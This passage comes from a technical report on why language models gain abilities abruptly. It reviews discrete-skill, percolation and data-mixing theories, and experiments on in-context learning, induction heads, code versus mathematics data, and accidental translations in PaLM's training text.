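The part of the loss above a is a power law in the number of skills, n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so this part of the loss is also a power law in model size.

With α = 0.4, the most common skill applies to 32% of tokens and the thousandth applies to about one token in 49,000. When a model learns the thousandth skill, its loss on those tokens drops abruptly, but its average loss over all tokens barely changes.

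To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity problems, each using its own three bits out of 100. Some problems appeared far more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned individual problems abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can occur, but the data were designed to fit it.

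The results on real text are less clear. Michaud's group measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can accommodate this if most tokens draw on several skills, but then its simple derivation no longer applies to those tokens. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one run per size.

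They also searched for the skills directly. If two tokens depend on the same skill, training on either should change the model's weights in a similar way. They grouped 10,000 tokens by this similarity, and many of the groups were coherent, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the match is encouraging but loose.

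*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) examines tokens that depend on several skills. Between two checkpoints, a model's weights move in many directions at once. The paper's method estimates how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each token, then groups tokens whose loss dropped at the same time in the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves identified the digit positions. Grouping by direction also revealed a breakthrough in carrying that the ordinary curves had hidden. The method found interpretable groups in a model of English too. A smooth loss curve can therefore conceal abrupt changes even on a single token, but these results don't show that everything a model learns is abrupt.

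The smooth curve is poor evidence for discrete skills, because other assumptions also lead to it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) obtains a power law from two measurable properties of language, and cites experiments where the loss followed a power law although the data had no explicit power-law structure. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks, but its model suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel.

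In the quanta model, if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the excess loss should fall as steps^(−α/(α+1)), which gives an exponent of 0.29 when α is 0.4. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates this exponent. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to reach the nth skill grows only in proportion to n under some common optimizers. The loss then falls equally fast with steps and with parameters, which seems closer to published scaling laws.

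*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why increasing model size helps less when unique text is scarce. Repeating the same text doesn't supply examples of new rare skills, so a larger model has less to learn with its extra parameters.

### When scattered facts join up

When links are added at random to a large network, they form only small, separate clusters at first. Beyond a certain number of links, one cluster begins to include a substantial share of the network. Physicists call this process percolation. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) proposes that a model generalizes when the facts it has seen connect in this way. The paper uses "emergent" more strictly than the rest of this report does. It requires several tasks to improve together and nonlinearly, and the improvement must coincide with the model learning a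 structure that underlies its data.

The researchers trained a small GPT-style transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes, and each entity could have 15% of the properties in its class. Most of the training was on producing valid sentences, and a fifth was on two narrower tasks, unscrambling a sentence and building one from given words.

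The model learned in three phases:

| Training steps | What the model learned | Effect on the narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar | Single words in unscrambled sentences more often correct |
| About 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects go together | Sudden gains on both tasks, shortly afterwards |
| About 10,000 | Which descriptions suit which entities | Steady gains on sentences with descriptions, after a slight delay |

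In the last phase, the share of descriptions that fit their entity rose from just over 10% to 30–35%. The model had seen only some of the valid pairs, so memorization alone could have produced at most 20%, and the model must have inferred other pairs.

The percolation model covers this last phase. It links each entity to every property it was seen with in training. For example, the training text might describe a man as walking and as stoic, a lawyer as walking, and a telephone as ringing. The text never describes the lawyer as stoic, but a path of three links connects them, from the lawyer to walking, to the man, to stoic. No path connects the lawyer to ringing. If D is the table of seen pairs, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, then D × Dᵀ × D shows which pairs are connected by such three-link paths. The entry for the lawyer and stoic is 0 in D but 1 in the product, while the entry for the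 lawyer and ringing is 0 in both.

With random links, a large cluster starts to form at about

√(number of entities × number of properties)

links. For this language that is about 4,000 links out of 16.2 million conceivable pairs. Since the model sees more pairs as training goes on, the transition should come later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. Four times as many properties should double the wait.

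Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this shift. When they divided the training steps by the square root of that number, the transitions in the choice of descriptions lined up. Few theories of emergence make a numerical prediction about timing that an experiment could contradict. On unscrambling, however, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties made the delay eight times as long. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers have no explanation for either exponent.

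The percolation formula also predicts a change in slope rather than a jump in performance, because just past the threshold the large cluster grows in proportion to the number of extra links. That fits the third phase. The sudden gains at about 1,000 steps, however, came from learning which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and the formula doesn't predict when that happens.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies the idea to skills instead of facts. In this theory, a model can do a task once paths connect all the skills the task requires, which produces a sharp transition as models grow. Lubana's group left natural language to future work and suggested looking for such structures in the Pythia checkpoints.

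### Telling the theories apart

The theories can all be true of different abilities, or of different stages in learning the same one. They still disagree about what an experimenter should see:

| | Composition | Discrete skills | Percolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Reliability of the parts | Average loss | Number of facts seen |
| Abrupt | Success on the whole task | Each single skill | Start of generalization to unseen pairs |
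| Distinctive prediction | Separate scores on the parts determine the score on the whole | Rarer skills arrive later, by a fixed rule | More properties delay the transition by a square-root rule |

Suppose a laboratory doubled the training examples that use one skill. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, as in the discrete-skills theory, the model should learn the skill in half as many steps. If the abrupt gain comes from composition, a task that needs the skill should improve much only if that skill was limiting performance. If it comes from percolation, more examples of pairs already seen should make no difference, but new pairs should make the transition happen earlier.

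*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that when an ability emerged in training varied widely with the random seed. This limits the discrete-skills account, because how often a skill appears in the training text can't be the only thing that determines when a model learns it.

### Nobody has a list of the skills

The experiments that best fit these theories use tasks whose parts the researchers chose. We don't have a known list of parts for natural tasks. A maths word problem may need reading, planning and arithmetic, or each of these may consist of several smaller skills, or the model may solve the problem in some other way.

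Without a list of the skills a task needs, the product rule can fit almost any change in accuracy. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises from 13% to 66%. Four skills that each improve from 0.6 to 0.9 would explain this, and so would two skills that each improve from 0.36 to 0.81. For any number of skills n, taking the nth root of each score gives skill reliabilities that fit. The discrete-skills theory is equally flexible, because some arrangement of skills will match any curve after the fact. According to Michaud and colleagues, a task improves gradually if its skills are spread widely through the order of learning, and jumps if it depends on one skill or on several that are learned close together.

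Statistical analyses haven't produced an agreed list of basic skills. Liu and colleagues describe an analysis of 27 tasks that found three underlying factors, and a later one of 44 tasks that found eight. Both used the scores of finished models, so abilities that rise and fall together across models can look like one skill even if the models use separate mechanisms for them.

Liu's group avoided the problem by building composite tasks from known parts, but they stress that the parts reflect their own design and may not be the units that a model uses. Models sometimes learned a composite task before its parts, so even a person who had designed both couldn't be certain which skills the model needed.

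Michaud's group suggests that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This estimate could be made before any model has the ability, but someone must first recognise which tokens depend on it. That is fairly easy for adding two numbers, but nobody knows which tokens to count for planning a proof.

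## Which features of the training text produce new abilities?

Even without a list of skills, researchers can change the training text and measure what a model learns. Some build an artificial dataset with a chosen feature. If an ability appears, the feature was enough to produce it, at least in a small model on a simple task. Others remove a feature from ordinary text to test whether language models depend on it in practice to learn the ability.

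### Bursts, rare words and shifting meanings

A model could predict text fairly well without learning to use examples in a prompt, because most words keep their meaning from one document to the next and the model could store those meanings in its weights. But words also come in bursts. An unusual surname may occur ten times on one page and then not again for a million words. Most distinct words are rare, and many change meaning with context.

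*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such properties lead to in-context learning, using handwritten characters in place of words. Given eight characters, each followed by its label, a 12-layer transformer had to predict the label of a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could in principle memorize the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy its label from earlier in the sequence.

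Two tests showed which strategy a model had learned. In one, the model saw four examples each of two characters that were new to it, with one character randomly assigned the label 0 and the other 1. Memory couldn't help, and guessing would score 50%. In the other, the model had to label a familiar character that was missing from the examples, which it could do only from memory.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. It also improved as the number of different characters grew from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and mirroring the images. Burstiness and a large number of characters were both necessary. Giving each character several possible labels, with only one used within any sequence, also helped, as did showing each character in 20 people's handwriting instead of one person's. Both changes make labels harder to memorize,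 while the examples in the sequence remain useful.

Most of these models learned one strategy at the expense of the other, whereas language models can do both. Chan's group got both by making some characters much more common than others, so that the frequency of the character with rank x was proportional to

1 / x^α

At α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the model learned from examples but memorized nothing. At high values of α, it memorized characters but did not learn new ones from examples. At α = 1, it memorized the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from examples. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the ten most common make up about 29% of all appearances, and the thousandth most common makes up only 0.01%. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern, with α close to 1, although the best value in the experiment may depend on how the model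 was trained.

The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never beat chance on new characters, even with the same training data and number of parameters.

These results come from a toy setting. The training sequences already looked much like few-shot prompts, with input-label pairs followed by a question, and web pages rarely have that form.

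### Removing parallel phrases from real text

Ordinary text contains many pairs of phrases that share a similar template. A medical article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a few lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call such pairs parallel structures and propose that they serve the same function as examples in a prompt.

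To find them, the researchers used the smallest GPT-2 model. They trained it for one step on earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether it then predicted the last token of a later phrase better. The strength of the link is

log p(token | later phrase, after the step) − log p(token | later phrase, before the step)

A large positive value means that learning the earlier phrase helps with the later one, which suggests that the two share a template. The phrases in the strongest pairs were often far apart, 343 tokens on average.

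Chen's group then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token. They continued pretraining four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion parameters) on the damaged text. For comparison, they damaged the same number of tokens chosen at random, or tokens that depend on distant context without being part of a parallel structure. The table shows how far accuracy exceeded guessing, in percentage points, averaged over nine simple tasks such as turning "fly" into "flew". The prompts contained 64 to 128 examples.

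| Tokens replaced | 345M | 744M | 1.6B | Average relative loss, all four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 | – |
| Random selection | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 1.5% |
| Other long-range dependencies | 28.1 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 51.1% |

Literal repetition accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers left intact the pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens and damaged only the looser parallels, in-context learning still fell by 37.9%, and even the ability to copy a string fell by 82%.

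Removing parallel structures from the training text damaged the models' ability to learn from the prompt, but not their ability to do the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the largest model scored 62.4% with those structures removed and 62.1% with random tokens removed instead.

This is stronger evidence about real text than the experiment with characters, and it extends slightly beyond a billion parameters. The relative loss was smaller in the two largest models, at 37% and 38%, than in the 345-million-parameter model, at 52%. However, all four models could already learn from examples before the experiment began. Ending a familiar template with a random token also removes a lesson and trains the model to expect templates to break off. The experiment therefore shows that training on text with broken parallels can weaken in-context learning. Testing whether a new model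 would fail to acquire the ability without those parallels would require pretraining from scratch, which Chen and colleagues could not afford.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

Researchers have studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, by training models from scratch on altered data. Aoyama and colleagues developed a formula that uses batch size and passage length to predict when these heads form. They also studied whether the heads form at all.

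According to the formula, doubling the passage length reduces the number of updates before the heads form by about a third, but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed in a billion tokens of training. Short passages leave little room for a pair of tokens to occur twice. The heads also failed to form when the passages were long but only 30% of them contained a repeated pair. Above that level, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started to form, but didn't change when they started.

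To measure the effect of repetition more precisely, the researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages and varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, as the second A does in A B … A. Reliability is how often B then follows again. About 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair whether frequency is 90% and reliability 10% or the reverse. Induction heads formed only when reliability was the higher of the two, since copying what came next last time makes sense only if it usually comes next again.

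Across 60 models, the boundary between success and failure was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If half of all tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 20% is enough. The required reliability rises to about 37% if one token in ten is a repeat, and to about 89% if one in a hundred is.

Finally, the researchers invented languages with 10,000 tokens to test which other properties mattered. When each token was independent of the one before it, the main measure detected no induction heads even at 90% frequency and 90% reliability, though other measures showed some copying. When tokens depended on their neighbours, high repetition always produced the heads. The language's other properties mattered only near the boundary. At 10% frequency and 30% reliability, the heads formed only in a language that combined categories of similar words with the skewed word frequencies that had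 helped in Chan's experiment.

In artificial text, reliable repetition and dependence between neighbouring tokens together are therefore enough to produce the ability, and some repetition is necessary. These experiments used a two-layer model with about 50 million parameters. The researchers used larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, only to check the timing formula, so nobody has tested the boundary at that size.

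### Why a small share of facts may teach a model nothing

Induction heads need a pattern to be common within a passage. For factual knowledge, the pattern's share of the whole training mixture can matter just as much, as the experiments with invented biographies mentioned earlier show. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented up to 1.28 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They trained Pythia-style models from scratch on a mixture of these people's biographies and educational web pages. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", whose wording had varied during training.

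For a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including 320,000 biographies, the results were as follows, averaged over three seeds. Guessing scores 0.4%.

| Share of biographies in the text | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts completed correctly | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

A 410-million-parameter model trained on text that included 1.28 million biographies got almost none of the biographical facts right when biographies made up 30% of the text, but 80% right when they made up 40%. When the share of biographies was held constant, small models learned almost none of the facts, while models above a certain size got more than 60% right. That minimum size was smaller when the share was larger.

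The 70-million-parameter model still learned almost nothing when Gu's group trained it sixteen times as long at a share of 20%, so that each person appeared about 3,000 times. This suggests that the models that failed did not do so simply because each biography was repeated too few times.

Gu and colleagues explain this through limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture. Capacity therefore goes to whichever text gives the larger reduction in loss for each unit of storage. Suppose that one more unit would reduce the loss on web text by 3 and the loss on biographies by 6. These reductions count in proportion to each text's share:

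| | Gain from web text | Gain from biographies | Better use of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% biographies | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | Web text |
| 40% biographies | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | Biographies |
| 20% biographies, larger model | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | Biographies |

The last row is different because a larger model has already learned the most useful regularities of web text, so using more storage for web text helps less. The biographies don't have this diminishing return because all the invented facts are equally common. Once one fact is worth storing, they all are, so the number of facts learned rises abruptly.

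In the formal version, M is the model's capacity, r the share of biographies and p how often each fact occurs within them. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, C + A / M^α, the model should store the facts when

r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

The left side is the gain from storing facts and the right side is the gain from web text. Solving for M gives the smallest capacity that is enough:

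M = [(1 − r) × αA / (r × p)]^(1/(α+1))

The researchers measured α as 0.283 on their web text. With that value, raising the share from 20% to 40% should roughly halve the size at which a model starts to learn the biographies.

The theory also predicts how rare a fact can be before a model of a given size fails to learn it. A model ten times as large should learn facts about 19 times rarer. To test this, Gu's group made some biographies far more common than others and found the rarest group that each model had learned. The measured figure was about 14 times, reasonably close to the prediction.

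Another prediction is that a model can learn more facts when it sees fewer of them. With 1.28 million biographies making up 20% of the training text, the 410-million-parameter model got 0.4% of the answers right. Discarding half of the biographies and repeating the others twice as often raised accuracy to 37%. When 62.5% of the biographies were kept instead, each fact's frequency was below the threshold, and accuracy was 1%.

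The evidence is weaker for large models. The threshold in the share of biographies also appeared at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs used only 1 or 2 billion tokens and at most 20,000 biographies. The capacity argument assumes a fully trained model, so the threshold in these short runs could come from too little training. For real facts, the researchers tested already trained Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on questions about Wikipedia subjects, using page views to measure popularity. Larger models knew about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law with model size. This fits the theory, but page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in the training text, and the researchers did not change that text to test its effect.

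Facts also appear in ordinary text with a wide range of frequencies. If each fact has its own threshold, a model will pass these thresholds one after another as it grows, and its total knowledge will rise smoothly. That would explain why GPT-3's trivia scores improved without a jump. This explanation resembles the theory of discrete skills, in which models learn common skills before rare ones.

Procedures, like facts, can have thresholds in the mixture. Gu's group replaced the pages that mentioned "slope" in a collection of mathematical web text with exercises on calculating the slope between two points. Small models again went from failure to success as the share of exercises or the model size increased. One model reached 60% accuracy after seeing less than 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a procedure. The group found a similar threshold for choosing the largest of 30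 numbers between 0 and 99. Accuracy of 60% is less impressive on that task, because a model that always answered 99 would be right 26% of the time.

### Does training on code improve reasoning?

Many developers believe that training on code makes models better at reasoning in general. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains the idea by noting that programs are logically consistent, build complex operations out of simple ones and are less ambiguous than ordinary language. Early support came from comparing models that happened to differ in how much code they were trained on. In one comparison from 2024, the model trained on code did better at several kinds of reasoning, but it was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion for the other model.

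Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) controlled for this in two ways in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* In one series of models, the training data always totaled 132 billion tokens, so each token of code replaced a token of English. In the other, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of English, plus any added code. The models had 374 million parameters, and the researchers trained five models with different random seeds on each mixture.

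More code in the training text mostly helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, as code does. It improved arithmetic and helped models translate new kinds of sentences into a formal notation, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula. But it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

A much larger experiment found that standalone programs in the training text do little to improve mathematical reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven categories. They separated standalone programs, with the comments and explanations removed, from text that mixes code with ordinary language, such as a worked problem in statistics. They trained models with and without the standalone programs, and when they left the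 programs out, they increased the other categories to keep the total constant. Both versions included the mixed text.

In the main comparison, the model trained with standalone programs scored 14% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the one trained without them. The difference was small on GSM8K's school problems and larger on harder tests. Zhao's group repeated the experiment with two ordinary ("dense") models and two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each cell shows the score with standalone programs and then without them, in per cent:

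| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 4.2 / 0.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 9.9 / 13.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, all four models did better without the programs. On OlympiadBench, which is even harder, all four did better with them, although the main model had shown a large difference in the other direction. The results support the conclusion that standalone code does not generally help mathematical reasoning, but they are too inconsistent to show that it generally hurts.

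Removing code from a fixed budget leaves room for more of everything else, including mathematical text, so even the gain on MATH500 may not mean that code interferes with mathematics. Separating these two explanations at this scale would require an experiment like Petty's second series, which added code to a constant amount of other text.

Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies found broader benefits because they counted more kinds of text as code. One 2025 study that favoured a mixture with about a quarter code counted web formats such as Markdown and HTML, which contain a lot of ordinary prose. Differing definitions may not explain every disagreement, however. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one source at a time from the training text of models with fewer than a billion parameters. Including StarCoder, a large collection of code, improved predictions of mathematical text as well as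 code. It helped mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped code. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not how many problems they solved, so its findings and those of Zhao and colleagues may both be right.

Removing mathematical text had a much larger effect than removing code. The 5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 38.0% to 11.6% on MATH500 and from 64.6% to 44.3% on GSM8K. The model could still solve 44% of GSM8K's maths word problems, so it had clearly learned some mathematics from other text. Web pages, books and the mixed text with code all contain calculations, so removing the "mathematics" category doesn't show how a model would perform if it had seen no mathematics at all.

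### Facts and worked solutions

The form of mathematical text matters as well as its quantity. Zhao's group trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick out mathematical text with a similarly explicit structure, such as solutions divided into cases and steps. Replacing some of the other mathematical text with these examples raised average mathematics scores by a relative 18%. Scores rose by 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench but fell by 6% on GSM8K. The selected texts were also about five times as long as the texts they replaced and had more steps, so structure may not be the only reason for the gain.

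*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar benefit at a larger scale. It compared two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The model whose training text had step-by-step thinking added to it did better, especially in mathematics, where it came close to a Llama model of the same size trained on far more text.

Worked solutions show how to combine facts, but each one covers only a few of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied this trade-off in an artificial world of 32 people connected by 32 kinds of relationship. A question might require the model to find someone's neighbour and then that neighbour's boss. The training text stated every relationship separately, but its worked solutions used only some of them. Each test question required at least one relationship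 that had never appeared in a worked solution.

Models trained on a mixture of separate facts and worked chains did better than models trained on either alone. They could use a fact in a chain even if they had seen that fact only as a separate statement, as long as they had learned from other chains how to combine facts. In the product rule for composite tasks, the separate facts raise the model's accuracy on each part, and the chains raise the factor c, the probability of combining the parts correctly.

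For a simplified transformer, Huang's group calculated how much of the training loss should come from separate facts. If chains have L steps and a fraction q of the facts never appears in them, the best weight for separate facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × (1 − q)

When 30% of the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight for separate facts is 54% with two-step chains and 60% with four-step chains. The researchers suggest that the weight rises because longer chains use up more of a fixed training budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts more valuable.

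They then trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of real mathematical text, varying the share of worked solutions. The table shows the loss on solutions to GSM8K problems and the typical probability of each correct token that it implies:

| Share of worked solutions | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.785 | 1.613 | 1.608 | 1.768 | 7.513 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 17% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 0.05% |

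The collection of worked solutions had only 277 million tokens, so the model saw each solution about 7 times at a share of 20% and 36 times at 100%. The collapse at 100% comes mostly from this repetition, and the best share would probably be higher with more distinct solutions. The best share did fall when the researchers restricted the model to part of the collection.

The timing of worked solutions also mattered. In a separate set of runs, Huang and colleagues kept these solutions at 20% of all the tokens but introduced them at different points in training. The loss was 1.744 when the solutions were present from the start, 1.853 when they were introduced after 60% of training, and 2.411 after 80%. These losses measure how well a small model predicts solutions, not how well it solves the problems itself. The researchers did not test larger models or the effect of later training.

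## Can an ability be traced back to particular training text?

Researchers can alter the training text to see what a chosen kind of text contributes, or they can start from something a finished model does and look for the text it learned this from. For an ability that nobody trained on purpose, they sometimes find an ordinary source that developers had overlooked, most clearly in the case of translation.

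### Thirty million accidental translations

Google's largest PaLM model can translate between English and many other languages, and is especially good at translating into English. Its developers did not deliberately include translation examples in its training text, which came mostly from social media, web pages and books. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined whether translations had got in by accident.

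They divided the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and used a language tagger to find pieces that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. A second model converted each sentence in these pieces into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers then paired the closest sentences across the two languages. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence, for a total of more than 30 million sentence pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only pairs with English and could not detect translations of single words or phrases.

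Translations make up a minority of bilingual text. Of the 100 English-French pieces the researchers read, 20 contained translations in the usual sense and another 20 had looser equivalents, such as a summary in the other language. The rest included foreign names and bibliographies, conversations that switched between languages, and unrelated text that happened to share a web page. The translations were good. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, which here runs from 0 to 100, compared with 38.1 for the same kind of system trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard collection.

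The accidental translations also showed how to prompt PaLM. Many of them labeled a sentence with the language's name in that language, such as "Français:" instead of "French:". When the researchers copied this format, zero-shot translation out of English improved from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure of overlapping characters, mainly because PaLM answered in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the format made no difference.

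To test whether the translations had caused the ability, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on about 105 billion tokens of the same kind of text. They first replaced the examples with translations, 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. Then they replaced all bilingual text with text in single languages, and finally they used only English. The table shows zero-shot BLEU scores for translating French, German, Italian and Spanish into English:

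| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than a tenth. Larger models may be better at learning from weak evidence, such as words that look alike in two languages, and may also make better use of whatever the filter missed. Briakou and colleagues suspect that both factors contributed. The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on "English" could translate, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet. They did not retrain PaLM, so the experiment can't show how much its ability depended on the 30 million pairs.

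A later experiment also put text back to see whether the ability returned. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents were bilingual, and removing them lowered the average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, brought it back to 20.2, although they made up only about 0.3% of all the text. Restoring documents that mix languages without translating, which were five times as numerous, raised the score only to 12.4.

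The models trained without bilingual text often conveyed the gist of a sentence but not its exact words. One translated "his kids and his wife" into German as "his family and his wife". Other cross-language abilities depended little on bilingual text. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by 10% on average, and scores for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Shao and colleagues trained only one model for each language and mixture, but removing bilingual text lowered the score by about 10 points or more in all six translation directions. The source of the remaining 9.8 points is less clear, because their filter was also imperfect.

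*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model that saw all its parallel text at the beginning of pretraining completely lost its ability to translate after that text ran out.

PaLM's ability to translate is emergent only in the weaker of the two senses that Rogers and Luccioni distinguish, because its training text contained examples of translation, even though the developers had not planned to include them.

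### What each method can prove

These translation studies searched the training text and retrained models without part of it. A third method, the influence function, estimates how a model's output would change if a training text had slightly more weight in training.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The model had text from which it could have learned the ability | Whether it learned the ability from that text |
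| Influence function | An estimate of how much each text helped or hurt a given output | How accurate the estimate is, and what would happen without a whole group of texts |
| Retraining | Whether a model trained in this way needs the text | Whether larger models need it, and which of the removed texts mattered |

The weakness of corpus search is easiest to see with facts, because it is clear what to look for. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched the 97 million web documents behind nanochat, a family of small open models, for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. For 73.9% of the questions, the answer appeared in one of the hundred top-ranked documents. A language model then checked whether the passages answered the question and rejected about one match in ten as a coincidence, which reduced the share to 66.2%. For instance, the answer to a question about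 the subject of a Justin Bieber song was "Rihanna", but the search found a passage about Icelandic musicians who had worked with her.

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 20% of the questions whose answers were in the training text and under 1% of the others. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for those found in one to five. This is good evidence that the models learned the facts from such documents, although widely repeated facts may also be easier in other ways. The models with 561 million parameters had the same documents available but answered under 1% even of the questions with known sources, so the presence of the text was not enough for a model to answer correctly.

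### Matching phrases across a whole corpus

A skill such as translation or arithmetic has no single answer to search for in the training text, so Antoniades, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, searched for pairs of related phrases, one from a task's input and one from its correct output. For translation from English to Spanish, one pair was "results of the vote" and "resultados de la votación". They selected pairs with a model that measures similarity of meaning, then counted how often both phrases occurred in the same document of the Pile, the 207-billion-token corpus used to train the Pythia models.

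Pythia models below about 400 million parameters scored near zero on translation and trivia questions, no matter how many pairs of matching phrases the corpus contained. Larger models scored better, especially where there were many pairs. The researchers concluded that an emergent ability requires both a large enough model and enough relevant text. However, the correlation alone can't show that the pairs caused the higher scores. Briakou and colleagues had found that the number of translations into or out of a language correlates at 0.94 with the amount of ordinary text in that language, so a model that sees more matching phrases in a language has usually also seen more ordinary text in it.

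The first version of the paper concluded that small models memorize and large ones generalize. A later revision made the conclusion depend on the task. The revision used the phrase counts to build a simple statistical model and measured how closely a language model's probabilities correlated with it. A high correlation suggests that the language model reproduces associations from its training text.

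| Task | Correlation with phrase counts | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly test knowledge | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the corpus |
| GSM8K maths problems | Not significant | Rankings agree less with the counts |

The trivia result is consistent with the model recalling stored facts. The translation result is compatible with the experiments by Shao's group, in which a little parallel text made a big difference, although the two seem to conflict. A model can learn how to translate from parallel documents and then produce sentences whose wording doesn't follow the phrase counts.

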